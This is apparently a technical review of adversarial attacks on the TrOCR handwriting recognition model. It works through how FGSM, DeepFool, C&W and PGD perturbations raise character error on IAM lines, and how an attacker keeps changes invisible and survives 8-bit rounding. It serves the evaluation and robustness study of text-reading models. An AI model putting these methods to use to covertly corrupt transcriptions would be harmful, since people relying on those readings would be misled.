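Li and colleagues reported a CER of 4.22% for the small TrOCR model, 3.42% for the base model and 2.89% for the large one. They also listed a lower CER, 2.75%, for a system by Diaz and colleagues that had the advantage of private training data and a separate language model.

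Two later designs did better with about a fifth of the large model's parameters. *DTrOCR* (Fujitake, 2023) removes the encoder and feeds image patches directly into a decoder initialized from the language model GPT-2. *DRetHTR* also has no separate transformer encoder, and its decoder replaces part of self-attention with a more efficient operation that gives characters less weight the further back they are.

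| Model | Year | Parameters | CER on IAM (2,915 test lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR small | 2021 | 62 million | 4.22% |
| TrOCR base | 2021 | 334 million | 3.42% |
| TrOCR large | 2021 | 558 million | 2.89% |
| DTrOCR | 2023 | 105 million | 2.38% |
| DRetHTR | 2026 | 107 million | 2.26% |

Agbeti-Messan and colleagues still listed *DRetHTR* as the state of the art on IAM in June 2026. It makes about one mistake per 50-character line, compared with about two for the small TrOCR. The difference of 0.12 percentage points between the last two rows is much less certain. At 50 characters a line, it amounts to about 175 characters in the whole test set, and around ten badly misread lines could account for that.

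Pretraining on synthetic handwriting seems to have reduced error a great deal. The error rate of a smaller version of the *DRetHTR* model fell from 4.35% to 2.97% with pretraining on 17 million lines set in handwriting fonts. *DRetHTR* evaluates accuracy, speed and memory but does not test adversarial perturbations.

The IAM comparisons in *DRetHTR* and by Agbeti-Messan and colleagues do not include general vision-language models, which take images and text and can do many tasks besides transcription. The most relevant published scores are for printed text and for models that are now old. On paragraphs from historical newspapers, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a CER of 6.06%, compared with 5.24% for a specialised transformer. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed German patents from 1877 to 1918 more accurately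 than human research assistants in 27 of 41 files, although it invented text in a few places.

Today's general models are far stronger than either of these, so the results don't show that specialised readers are still ahead on handwriting. An IAM score for one of today's models would need careful interpretation. IAM has been public for decades, so its lines may be in the training data. Its transcriptions also follow odd conventions, such as a space after an opening quotation mark, so a model that punctuated normally would lose points.

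### When the correct text is wrong

Clean error also includes mistakes in the labels, the reference transcriptions used for scoring. Kizilirmak and Yanikoglu examined IAM samples with wrong labels in their error analysis. *DRetHTR* leaves out lines with faulty labels when it picks the three hardest for its model. One of those three was entirely in capitals, and the model transcribed most of it in lower case.

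The clearest measurement of what bad labels do comes from another collection, the letters of the sixteenth-century Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger. It has about 155,000 lines, and software matched existing transcriptions of whole pages to the individual lines. The software often went wrong where a word ran over from one line to the next, putting the whole word on one line and nothing on the other. Jungo, Wegmann and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Ground Truth Quality on Handwriting Recognition*, had people check 1,900 test lines, mainly to repair such words, and 1,463 of them needed fixing. (The check concentrated on this known problem, so the error rate in the collection as a whole is presumably lower.)

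Correcting the labels, without changing the trained models or the images, lowered TrOCR's CER on these lines from 18.56% to 14.54%. It lowered the CER of PyLaia, an older type of network, from 19.47% to 12.89%, which put PyLaia ahead of TrOCR. Removing suspicious lines from the training set was much less effective and made the results slightly worse in most cases, probably because it also removed too many good lines.

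If a line's label is wrong, an untargeted attack on that line counts as a success even if the perturbation did nothing. If the attacker also computes the gradient from that label, the perturbation pushes the model away from text it wasn't going to output. The simplest remedy is to attack only lines that the model already transcribes correctly, though this excludes the difficult handwriting.

The tester can also compare the output under attack with the model's own output on the clean image. This isolates the change the perturbation caused, but the clean CER is then zero by definition. Beerens and Higham aren't entirely clear about which comparison they made. They define the correct answer as the dataset's label, then describe a comparison with "the original decoded labels", which could mean TrOCR's own unperturbed output. The choice again makes little difference at a CER above 1, but it would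 matter for very small perturbations, where the attack adds only a few percentage points.

### Other handwriting benchmarks

IAM covers one language and one kind of document. *DRetHTR* gives results for nine other handwriting collections, with a separately fine-tuned model for each. These are some of them, next to the best score from another system that it lists:

| Benchmark | Handwriting | CER of DRetHTR | Best other CER listed |
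|---|---|---|---|
| RIMES | French, many writers | 1.81% | 1.91% |
| READ-2016 | Historical archive documents | 4.21% | 3.59% |
| LAM | One writer over six decades | 2.52% | 2.9% |
| Bullinger, frequent writers | Sixteenth-century letters | 7.09% | 8.2% (TrOCR) |
| Bullinger, other writers | Sixteenth-century letters | 7.94% | 9.6% (TrOCR) |

The LAM figure is an average over tests in which the model read handwriting from a decade it hadn't trained on. *HTR-ConvText* (2025) reports a CER of 2.7% on LAM, which it calls a record, but the two numbers are comparable only if both models used the same split of the data.

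No one seems to have published a measurement of a small-perturbation attack on a transformer reader for any of these benchmarks. Beerens and Higham used IAM and one sentence in Beerens's own handwriting. Old manuscripts would be worth testing because stains and uneven paper might hide a larger perturbation. Imgur5K is also a good candidate. *AttentionHTR* (2022) describes it as 8,094 images of handwriting by about 5,305 people, taken from an image-sharing website. Its images are closer to what a public transcription service would receive from strangers.

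Before attacking TrOCR on a new benchmark, a tester needs to measure its error on the clean images, because it may not be able to read them. *Transformer-based HTR for Historical Documents* (Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues, 2022) reports that the large model had a character error rate of 57.48% on sixteenth-century Latin poems handwritten by Rudolf Gwalther, which fell to 2.55% after further training on 3,603 lines of his handwriting. Before that training, the model read too little correctly for an attack to make much difference. The further-trained model has different weights from the one that Beerens and Higham attacked, so a tester would have to compute new perturbations for it and measure its clean error again.

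## Setting the size of the perturbation

After measuring the clean error, a tester has to decide how much an attack may change the line image. Without a limit, the attacker could replace one written word with another. Testers usually set the limit with a *norm*, a formula that combines the changes to all the pixels into a single number.

### Largest change and Euclidean length

The *maximum norm* is the largest change to any one pixel:

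‖Δx‖∞ = max |Δxᵢ|

The *Euclidean norm* is the length of the perturbation as a vector, so every pixel contributes to it:

‖Δx‖₂ = √(Δx₁² + Δx₂² + … + Δxₙ²)

FGSM works with the maximum norm and changes every pixel by the full amount. Beerens and Higham compared all their attacks, including FGSM, by Euclidean length.

Perturbations of similar Euclidean length can look quite different. In a line image of 1,800 by 120 pixels, changing every pixel by one grey level gives a length of √216,000, or about 465 grey levels. Turning three white pixels black gives √3 × 255, or about 442. The maximum norm is 1 in the first case and 255 in the second, but it is the same whether a given change is made to one pixel or to all of them.

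### Why norms only approximate visibility

Beerens and Higham call norms proxies for visibility, but norms can be poor proxies. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of shifting the whole image slightly, which people hardly notice but which has a large norm. If a line of handwriting moves one pixel to the right, the pixels along the edge of every stroke change a lot.

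In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested whether norms measure how visible a perturbation is to people. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation until they could just notice it. If a norm measured visibility, all perturbations of the same photograph would become noticeable at the same value of that norm.

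Participants noticed different changes at different sizes, whether size was measured by the maximum norm or the Euclidean norm. On the cat photograph, the median participant noticed a small rectangle at a change of 35 grey levels and a large one at 12. On the macaw, the median Euclidean length was 1,049 for noise from PGD (an attack that takes many small FGSM-like steps) and 4,402 when every value moved towards mid-grey. Location also mattered, since participants noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 grey levels when the values were scattered over the cat photograph, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. Every norm of this family gives those two patterns the same size at equal strength, so none of them can correctly measure how noticeable a change is.

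A distance based on a neural network may do better. In the viewer study from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), the visibility of attacks correlated strongly (0.94) with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal values of an image classifier. Sen and colleagues had poor results with a different classifier's last hidden layer, so the choice of network and layers seems to matter. Both studies used photographs, so a tester would have to check LPIPS on handwriting.

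Perturbations are probably easier to see on paper than in a photograph. Fur and leaves vary from pixel to pixel, which masks a little extra noise, while blank paper is almost uniform. Noise in the background of a line image may therefore be more noticeable than equally strong noise in the ink, especially along the edges of strokes, where the brightness already changes sharply. In earlier work on handwritten digits, Beerens and Higham confined perturbations to the ink, but their attacks on TrOCR can also alter the background.

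### Converting relative size to grey levels

Beerens and Higham give the size of a perturbation relative to the image:

ε = ‖Δx‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

This lets them compare line images with different numbers of pixels, but it doesn't tell a reader how strong the change is. Dividing both lengths by √n, where n is the number of pixels, turns them into root-mean-square averages:

root-mean-square change = ε × root-mean-square brightness

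Brightness here runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), before TrOCR's preprocessing. Beerens and Higham don't give a brightness for their images, and neither does the website of the *IAM Handwriting Database*, but 0.9 is a reasonable assumption. If 90% of the pixels are paper at grey level 240 out of 255 and 10% are ink at 80, the root-mean-square brightness is 0.90.

On that assumption, the sizes convert as follows:

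| ε | Root-mean-square change | Share of a limit of 8 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.23 grey levels | 3% |
| 0.003 | 0.69 grey levels | 9% |
| 0.01 | 2.3 grey levels | 29% |
| 0.035 | 8.0 grey levels | 100% |

The assumption is easy to check by computing the average over the IAM files, and a moderate error would make little difference. Even on a completely white image, ε = 0.01 would be only 2.55 grey levels, compared with 2.0 at a brightness of 0.8.

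The last column uses 8/255, or eight grey levels per pixel. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes this as the typical limit in tests of image classifiers, and Sun and colleagues used it as their main setting for attacks on DeepSeek-OCR, a newer model that reads whole pages. Beerens and Higham's untargeted tests with FGSM stop at ε = 0.0099, less than a third of 8/255.

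The comparison is less exact for attacks that change some pixels more than others. If ink covered 10% of the image and a perturbation with ε = 0.01 changed only the ink, the root-mean-square change in the ink pixels would be 7.3 grey levels, and some of them would probably change by more than 8.

Relative size also depends on whether the writing is dark on light or light on dark. Inverting the example scan would reduce its root-mean-square brightness from 0.90 to 0.22. The same perturbation would then have an ε about four times as large, although its strength in grey levels would be the same. A tester should therefore report grey levels as well as ε.

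### What happens when the attacker saves the image

An attack program computes with fractions of a grey level, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. Saving the perturbed image rounds each pixel, which erases any change of less than half a level. Beerens and Higham do not report a rounding step.

Beerens and Higham don't discuss how rounding to 8-bit grey levels would affect FGSM, but the effect follows from the conversion. Half a grey level corresponds to ε = 0.0022, so rounding would erase any FGSM perturbation below about 0.002, and TrOCR would receive the original scan. Above that, rounding would turn the perturbation into a change of one grey level until ε reaches about 0.0065, and of two grey levels for the rest of the range they tested. They evaluated FGSM at 100 values of ε, including zero. In 8-bit files, those 100 versions of a line would reduce to about three different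 images, including the original.

A perturbation that changes some pixels more than others may partly survive rounding to whole grey levels. If the changes at ε = 0.001 follow a bell curve, about 3% of the pixels would change by more than half a grey level. Rounding would enlarge those changes to a full level and remove the rest. If the perturbation is also proportional to the gradient, as in the best single step under a Euclidean limit, the rounded version would keep roughly a third of the linearly estimated effect on the loss. At ε = 0.01, the rounding error is about an eighth as large as the perturbation, so it should matter much less.

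Experiments on image classifiers confirm that rounding can ruin an attack. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) tested 20 published attack and verification tools and found that some successful results from 14 of them failed after conversion to whole grey levels. On photographs, the success rate of the C&W attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, fell from 100% to 10%. The rate for DeepFool, which steps towards the nearest point where the label changes, fell from 100% to 23%. FGSM's success rate on MNIST digits barely changed (98.61% to 98.58%), because its step was about 76 grey levels. Bu and colleagues also found GitHub users asking why their adversarial images stopped working once saved.

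C&W and DeepFool are fragile because they keep the perturbation so small that the image ends up only just past the point where the label changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that rounding the pixel values can push such an image back. Beerens and Higham's targeted C&W attack stops as soon as TrOCR outputs the chosen text, typically at a size near ε = 0.003. They found that these perturbations failed when rescaled, so rounding could well make them fail too. Their untargeted attacks are probably sturdier because they don't depend on one exact output.

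An attacker's simplest way round the problem is to use a larger perturbation that is still hard to see. A change of one whole grey level (ε = 0.0044) survives saving and is well within the range that Beerens and Higham tested. The attacker can also use the gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down, as *DMS* (2024) proposes, instead of rounding to the nearest whole number.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in which Carlini and Wagner introduced the C&W attack, describes another repair, which searches neighbouring whole-number images after rounding to restore the attack. It never failed in their experiments. The much worse result of Bu and colleagues came from running the published C&W code with its default settings. That result shows what happens when someone uses the tool without checking the saved file, but it doesn't show that rounding is a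 reliable defence.

In their test, Sun and colleagues clip the pixel values, round them to 8 bits and compress the image as a JPEG before DeepSeek-OCR reads it. They warn that rounding and compression can erase the signal their black-box attack relies on, because the attack compares the outputs for slightly different images.

### Pixels that are already white

A pixel can't be brighter than white, which has a value of 255. If the attack adds two grey levels to a white pixel, the software has to *clip* the result back to 255, and the change is lost. This matters more for text than for most photographs because so much of a page is close to white.

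The effect of clipping depends on the scan. If the paper has a grey level of 240, its pixels can be brightened by another 15 levels, so clipping would remove nothing from an FGSM perturbation of two levels. But if scanning software has cleaned up the background, leaving 90% of the pixels pure white, and the attack tries to brighten half of those, clipping cancels 45% of the pixel changes and reduces the perturbation's L2 norm by about a quarter. The attacker can still darken the white pixels, and can compensate by darkening them more.

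Beerens and Higham's attacks differ in whether they respect the valid range:

- C&W does so during its search, because it represents each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w. The targeted results use the image exactly as the search produced it. For the untargeted results, Beerens and Higham rescaled the perturbation to each test size, and enlarging it can take pixels out of range.
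- FGSM and DeepFool have no range limit in the form they used.
- Backward Error, a targeted attack that repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the model for the smallest sufficient change, originally had a range limit. They removed it to make the comparison with the other attacks closer.

They describe no clipping of the final images, so some of the inputs that TrOCR misread may have contained pixel values outside the range that image files can store. A tester can rule this out by scaling the perturbation, clipping and rounding the image, saving it as a PNG, and reloading it before measuring the perturbation's size or the model's error.

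### Whether people can see the change

Beerens and Higham call their perturbations "imperceptible" based on their own inspection of example images; they did not run a study with viewers. They show one IAM line with a C&W perturbation at several sizes and judge the change essentially invisible at all but the largest, ε = 0.1 (about 23 grey levels). They also show the ε = 0.01 perturbation by itself on a white background, where they could make out only a vague trace.

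Nobody could see a uniform change of 0.2 grey levels, because an ordinary 8-bit screen rounds to whole grey levels and can't display it. The same rounding removes the change when the image is saved. Changes of one or more whole grey levels survive saving and might be visible, so these are the sizes that need testing.

Viewer studies with photographs give some idea of where visibility begins, though they disagree:

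| Study | Images and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* | Bird photographs, perturbed or not; 330 people | Most perturbed images spotted at 4 grey levels, over 80% at 8 |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) | Face photographs, pick the perturbed one of three | 35% correct at 4 grey levels (chance is 33%), 60.8% at 8 |
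| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) | 25 perturbed and 25 clean images | 27.4% of perturbed images spotted at 8 grey levels, 42% at 16 |

Differences between the attacks account for some of the disagreement. In a second test in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, all the images had the same limit of 16 grey levels. Participants picked out 84% of the images from one attack but about 30% of those from two others.

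Sen and colleagues measured lower thresholds. Their medians correspond to an average change of about 4 grey levels per pixel value for FGSM noise on the panda, and a root-mean-square change of about 2 for PGD noise on the macaw. Their participants could go back to the original photograph at any time, which makes a change much easier to notice. A clerk checking a form has no original to compare it with and isn't looking for noise.

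The largest untargeted perturbations in the TrOCR study, at about 2.3 grey levels, are therefore close to the lowest of these thresholds. A casual reader would probably not notice them, but a suspicious reader who can zoom in or raise the contrast might see them on smooth paper. Changes of a single grey level are safer for the attacker.

A test on handwriting would be more informative than further comparisons with photographs. The tester could perturb IAM lines by 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, save them as 8-bit files, and mix them with clean lines in random order. Some lines should carry random noise of the same strength, to show whether people notice the attack's particular pattern or any noise at all. Each participant should see only one version of a line, unless the aim is to test people who have the original.

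Participants could rate on a five-point scale how sure they are that someone has altered each image, as in *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for running such studies. The tester also needs ratings for clean images. If people flag 40% of the perturbed lines and 40% of the clean ones, they can't see the perturbation.

Online participants don't always pay attention. *SCOOTER* includes six attention checks and marks anyone who fails two as inattentive. Sen and colleagues inserted four trials with a sudden, obvious change and kept 42 of their 68 participants. A finding of "no difference" is informative only if the study is large enough to detect a small difference. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed lines, if participants' true accuracy is 55% rather than the 50% expected from guessing, the study needs nearly 800 independent judgements at each perturbation size to have an 80% chance of a statistically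 significant result.

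## Making the model misread a line in any way

An image classifier makes one decision per image, while TrOCR makes about eleven for a line of IAM, one per token, each depending on the tokens before it. An attack on the whole line has to combine those decisions into one number that it can raise or lower. *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), an early attack on models that read text in photographs, argues that the losses of text-reading models are so varied and complex that attacks built for classifiers don't directly apply. TrOCR is an easier case because its training loss is a plain sum over tokens.

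Beerens and Higham adapted three white-box attacks on classifiers: FGSM, DeepFool and the attack of Carlini and Wagner (C&W). In the formulas below, hₜ(j) is the logit of token j at position t, and yₜ is the token that TrOCR outputs there when it reads the unperturbed line. Two tokens with invented logits show how the attacks differ:

| Correct token | Its logit | Runner-up | Its logit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
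| are | 9.0 | one | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| here | 12.0 | hear | 8.0 | 4.0 |

### FGSM: one step for the whole line

FGSM needs almost no adaptation. The attacker adds up the losses of all the tokens, computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the same amount δ:

Δx = δ · sign(∇ₓ Σₜ ℓₜ), where ℓₜ = −log p(yₜ)

The sum gives more weight to tokens the model is less sure of. The slope of a token's loss with respect to its own logit is −(1 − p), where p is the token's probability, so a token with a probability near 1 contributes very little to the gradient. If we ignore every token outside the table, "are" has a probability of 0.82 and "here" 0.98. Their weights in the gradient are 0.18 and 0.018, a ratio of ten to one. Where a pixel affects both tokens, the sign of its change will usually be the one that makes "are" less likely.

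If the summed loss includes the end token, as it does in training, FGSM also makes the model less likely to stop at the right place. If the model continues past that point, each extra character counts as an error.

### DeepFool: the shortest step to the runner-up

DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an image that changes the label a classifier gives it. It treats the logits as linear functions of the pixels, calculates how far the image is from the boundary with each other label, and moves the image towards the nearest boundary. It repeats these steps until the label changes.

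TrOCR has far too many boundaries to check them all, about 700,000 per line with a vocabulary of 64,044 tokens and eleven positions. Beerens and Higham found that the closest boundary was almost always the one with the second most likely token, so they checked only that one. They also found that one round was enough.

Let rₜ be the runner-up at position t, and mₜ = hₜ(yₜ) − hₜ(rₜ) the lead of the correct token. The gradient of the runner-up's logit minus the correct token's logit is

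wₜ = ∇ₓ [hₜ(rₜ) − hₜ(yₜ)]

and the shortest step that closes the gap, if the model is linear, is

sₜ = (mₜ / ‖wₜ‖₂²) · wₜ

The step has length mₜ / ‖wₜ‖₂, so a token with a larger lead needs a longer step. The attack computes a step for every token and adds them to get Δx = Σₜ sₜ.

In the two-token example, suppose both gradients have length 1 and are at right angles. The steps then have lengths 1.5 and 4.0, and their sum has length √(1.5² + 4.0²) = 4.27. The full summed step brings both tokens level with their runners-up. At half that length, "are" still leads by 0.75 and "here" by 2.0, so the output is unchanged. A step of length 1.5 aimed only at "are" would bring it level with "one".

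### C&W: shorten the perturbation, penalise every correct token

C&W searches for the perturbation that minimises

‖Δx‖₂² + c · Σₜ max(0, hₜ(yₜ) − max_{j≠yₜ} hₜ(j))

The first part is the squared length of the perturbation. The second is a penalty for each token that is still correct, equal to its lead over the best rival. A token that is already wrong adds nothing. The constant c sets how much extra length the attack will accept to reduce the penalty. (Anyone implementing this from the paper should know that it swaps the descriptions of the labels in its targeted and untargeted formulas. The untargeted penalty needs the model's original output.)

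In the example the penalty starts at 1.5 + 4.0 = 5.5. Suppose that after a few steps the logits are:

| Token | Its logit | Best rival's logit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 7.8 | 8.1 | 0 |
| here | 10.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 |

The penalty has fallen to 2.0. Beerens and Higham used c = 0.05, so the penalty term in the objective has dropped from 0.275 to 0.100. Take a line image of 1,800 by 120 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. If the perturbation so far has a root-mean-square size of 0.1 grey levels, its squared length is 216,000 × (0.1/255)² = 0.033. The objective is then 0.133, about half what it was.

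Making "here" wrong as well would lower the loss term in C&W's objective by at most another 0.100. This reduces the total objective only if the perturbation stays below about 0.2 grey levels, where its squared length alone reaches 0.133. Above that, minimizing the objective leaves "here" correct.

The same reasoning limits the perturbation for a whole line. C&W's search starts from almost no perturbation and returns the best one it has found, so the squared length can't exceed c times the total lead at the start. With c = 0.05 and eleven tokens that each lead by 6, the limit is 0.05 × 66 = 3.3, or about one grey level per pixel (ε ≈ 0.004).

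The search itself uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step for each variable separately. The main settings were:

- **Start:** a change of 0.00002 to every pixel in a random direction, on the 0-to-1 brightness scale
- **Adam:** a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.00001, which Beerens and Higham tuned by experiment
- **Stopping:** after 30 iterations, or after five in a row without improvement

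They kept the limit at 30 because the search often found wrong tokens easily and then spent the remaining iterations making the perturbation smaller.

Adam adjusts a variable w, which sets the pixel value x through x = ½(tanh(w) + 1). The slope of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.43 for ink at grey level 80 and 0.11 for paper at 240, so equal steps in w change ink pixels about four times as much as paper pixels. On a pure white background the slope is nearly zero, and 30 iterations change almost nothing. How much of the page C&W alters therefore depends on how the scanner rendered the background, which the study doesn't discuss.

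An attack that reruns the decoder and compares tokens position by position can also count far more errors than the model made. If TrOCR inserts one stray quotation mark at the start of a line and reads the rest correctly, every later token moves one place to the right. Almost all of the tokens then count as wrong and the penalty falls close to zero, although correcting the text takes only one or two edits. FGSM avoids this problem because it computes its gradient once, before any tokens have shifted.

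### The test on 1,861 lines

Beerens and Higham ran all three attacks on the small TrOCR model and the 1,861 IAM test images. They then rescaled every perturbation to the same set of sizes:

x′ = x + ε · (‖x‖₂ / ‖Δx‖₂) · Δx

They tested 100 values of ε, from 0 to 0.0099 in steps of 0.0001. The largest is about 2.3 grey levels. For each value, they had TrOCR read the perturbed lines and computed the mean CER. The three attacks together required 558,300 transcriptions.

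Rescaling takes little compute, because the attacker computes one perturbation per line and reuses it at every size. It also removes the effect of FGSM's δ and of the original length of a DeepFool or C&W perturbation, so only a perturbation's direction affects the comparison.

C&W produced the highest mean character error rate (CER) at small perturbation sizes. FGSM overtook it at larger sizes, but only after the mean CER had passed 1. Both attacks reached a CER above 1 at sizes where Beerens and Higham could see no difference in the image. DeepFool had the lowest CER of the three at every size tested.

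For comparison, the small model's published CER on clean IAM lines is about 4%.

A mean CER above 1 is hard to interpret because the output may still contain all of the original text. If TrOCR reads a 50-character line perfectly and then adds 60 characters of rubbish, the CER is 60/50 = 1.2. Beerens and Higham attribute most of the error at large sizes to insertions, so counting substitutions, deletions and insertions separately would have shown how much of the original text survived.

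The maximum output length also limits the CER, and Beerens and Higham don't give the one they used. At about five characters per token, a 50-character line could reach a CER of at most about 2 with a limit of 20 tokens, and about 10 with a limit of 100. Above a CER of 1, FGSM's advantage over C&W may therefore be largely longer wrong output, which wouldn't matter to a user whose transcription is already useless.

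### One line at three sizes

Beerens and Higham illustrate the C&W attack on the 50-character IAM line `" The Thetans, " he said, " are presumably here to`. They enlarged a single perturbation of this line to different sizes and ran TrOCR on each version.

At ε = 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, the output still resembles the line. "Thetans" becomes "Rhetau" and "are" becomes "one". Correcting the first word takes three edits and the second takes two, so these words alone bring the CER to 10%. Both look like mistakes a person might make reading bad handwriting, where an "n" is easily mistaken for a "u". A clerk would probably blame the handwriting. But saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase most of a perturbation this small.

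At ε = 0.01, just above the largest perturbation size in the main test, the output no longer matches the line. It is somewhat coherent, so it looks more like a misplaced piece of text than a failed transcription.

At ε = 0.1 the perturbation is about 23 grey levels and visible. TrOCR writes out part of the alphabet and then repeats "k /". The CER is lower than at the previous size, even though the output is more obviously broken. Beerens and Higham attribute this to token length. Twenty surplus five-character tokens add 100 characters to delete, while twenty single letters and slashes separated by spaces add only about 40.

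This is one line chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the output turns into plausible text or into a loop. Those rates would matter to anyone relying on staff to notice a failed transcription.

### Why C&W leads first and FGSM later

Beerens and Higham attribute C&W's early lead to its objective. C&W searches for the smallest perturbation that makes tokens wrong, while FGSM raises a loss that can grow a lot before any token changes. In the two-token example, the loss for "are" more than triples as its probability falls from 0.82 to 0.51, but the output is still "are". FGSM may also raise the loss mostly on one token.

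The choice of measure probably contributes as well. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, including pixels that hardly affect the output, and these changes all add to the Euclidean length. In the linear approximation, if the gradient's components follow a bell curve, an FGSM step raises the loss 80% as much as the best step of the same length. If only a tenth of the pixels matter, the figure falls to 25%. A comparison at equal maximum change per pixel would have favoured FGSM.

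At larger perturbation sizes, C&W is limited by its penalty, which disappears for a position once the token there is wrong. Replacing "are" with "one" removes the penalty there, even though the two words share a letter. When two tokens share many more letters, swapping them barely affects the CER. FGSM's loss has no such stopping point, so its direction lowers the correct token's logit as far as possible. Beerens and Higham suggest that this also keeps the logits of similar tokens low, which would leave the output further from the original.

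For the eleven-token line worked out above, every C&W result beyond ε ≈ 0.004 would come from enlarging a perturbation that the search is designed to keep small. Running C&W again with a larger c might well have closed the gap with FGSM. The original C&W attack also has a setting that requires the wrong label to lead by a chosen margin, which would serve the same purpose.

DeepFool targets only the runner-up, which is likely to be a similar token, and relies on a linear approximation at a single point. Beerens and Higham add that its step may be too small to change several tokens, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they rescaled every perturbation to the same length. A better explanation seems to be how DeepFool divides that length between tokens. As the two-token example showed, it gives most of the length to the tokens that are hardest to change, so a small perturbation may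 change none of them.

None of these explanations has been isolated in an experiment.

### Would random noise have done the same?

The study did not test random noise of equal size as a control, so some of TrOCR's added errors might come simply from the image being slightly noisier.

Sensitivity to random noise seems unlikely to explain much of an attack's success. Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier was far more accurate under random noise than under computed perturbations, and TrOCR's preprocessing should also weaken the noise. When resizing averages neighbouring pixels of a line 1,800 pixels wide, independent noise of 2.3 grey levels shrinks to about 1. An attack that computes its gradient through the resizing changes neighbouring pixels in ways that reinforce each other.

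The study's results also suggest that the perturbations don't act merely as noise. The three attacks did different amounts of damage at equal size, but the damage would have been about equal if only size mattered. Noise also wouldn't let an attacker choose to turn "not" into "now".

Still, a measurement would be better than these arguments, and it's easy to make. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of TrOCR with Varying Image Effects* examines effects such as font styles and background colours, but those changes are plainly visible, so they can't substitute for noise of two grey levels.

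A good control keeps everything about the perturbation except its direction. For FGSM, the tester can give every pixel a change of the same size with a random sign. For C&W, shuffling the changes among the pixels preserves their Euclidean length and distribution, although it also moves changes from the ink to the paper. A useful extra test, which keeps the spatial pattern, is to apply the perturbation computed for one line to another line of the same size. If it does as much damage there, the attack exploits a general weakness of the model and doesn't depend on the line's text.

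With 1,861 lines of about 50 characters each, even a rise of one percentage point in the CER would mean about 900 more errors. A control of this size would therefore show whether noise has a small effect or almost none.

### PGD, the missing stronger attack

Security researchers commonly use *projected gradient descent* (PGD) to find out how much damage is possible within a fixed limit. It repeats FGSM with smaller steps. In the notation of Sun and colleagues, with L for the loss, each step is

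xᵢ₊₁ = Proj[xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵢ), y))]

Here α is the step size, f is the model and Proj brings the image back within the limit whenever a step takes it outside. Suppose the limit is two grey levels per pixel and the step is half a level. A pixel that moves the same way every time reaches the limit after four steps. A fifth step would change it by 2.5 levels, so the projection reduces the change to 2. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the pixel moves back. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length.

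PGD improves on FGSM by computing a new gradient after each step. FGSM relies on the gradient at the clean image, where "are" had ten times the weight of "here". Once "are" has become "one", that gradient is out of date.

C&W recomputes its gradient too, up to 30 times per line, but it uses those steps to find a small perturbation, which Beerens and Higham then enlarged. They didn't run any attack that, like PGD, uses many steps to do as much damage as possible at a given perturbation size. PGD would probably have reached a CER of 1 with a smaller perturbation than either FGSM or C&W, so the published curves are best read as a lower limit on the damage a white-box attacker could do by changing pixel values.

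The amount of computation required may explain the omission. A PGD perturbation is computed for one size limit and can't simply be rescaled to another. Running forty steps on 1,861 lines at 99 limits would take about 7.4 million gradients, compared with 1,861 for FGSM. Using five well-chosen limits would reduce that to about 372,000.

PGD can keep raising the loss of a token that is already wrong while its neighbours stay correct, because a single token's loss has no upper limit. Capping each token's contribution to the total loss is a simple remedy. The tester should also keep the image with the highest CER found during the attack, since the image with the highest loss may not produce the worst transcription.

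### Other choices that affect the measured damage

Several smaller decisions push the measured CER up or down, compared with what an attacker could do to a working TrOCR system:

| Choice in the study | Effect on the measured CER | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scored each perturbation at exactly size ε | Too low | An attacker may use any size up to the limit, and a smaller one is sometimes worse for the model |
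| Kept c = 0.05 for C&W at every size | Too low at larger sizes | The search favours small perturbations |
| May have scored against the dataset labels | Too high by a few percentage points | The model's ordinary mistakes count as damage |
| Reported no rounding or final clipping | Probably too high at small sizes | Saving the image can erase tiny changes |
| Used greedy decoding | Perhaps too high at small sizes | Beam search might recover some lines |
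| Attacked only the small model | Unknown | The base and large models might be easier or harder to fool |

Beerens and Higham define FGSM's loss using the model's output labels. If TrOCR misreads "commented" as "cornmented" on the clean image, the attack pushes the output away from "cornmented", which can restore the correct word. That correction would lower the CER measured against the dataset label but raise the CER measured against the model's clean output. Reporting both scores removes the ambiguity, and both can be computed from the same transcriptions.

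Rounding pixel values when saving an image could also change the ranking of C&W and FGSM, because C&W leads when perturbations are small, and rounding removes much of a small perturbation.

### What has followed since 2023

No one appears to have published a repeat of the untargeted experiment on TrOCR. Work on other text-recognition models gives some support to the general finding, though it uses different measures.

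The most similar study is *TopoReformer* (2025), which tests attacks on five older text recognisers. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on nearly 100% of the images, yet one of the recognisers, CRNN, still read about 48% of the characters correctly. An attack's success rate therefore doesn't show how much of the text was misread, which CER measures.

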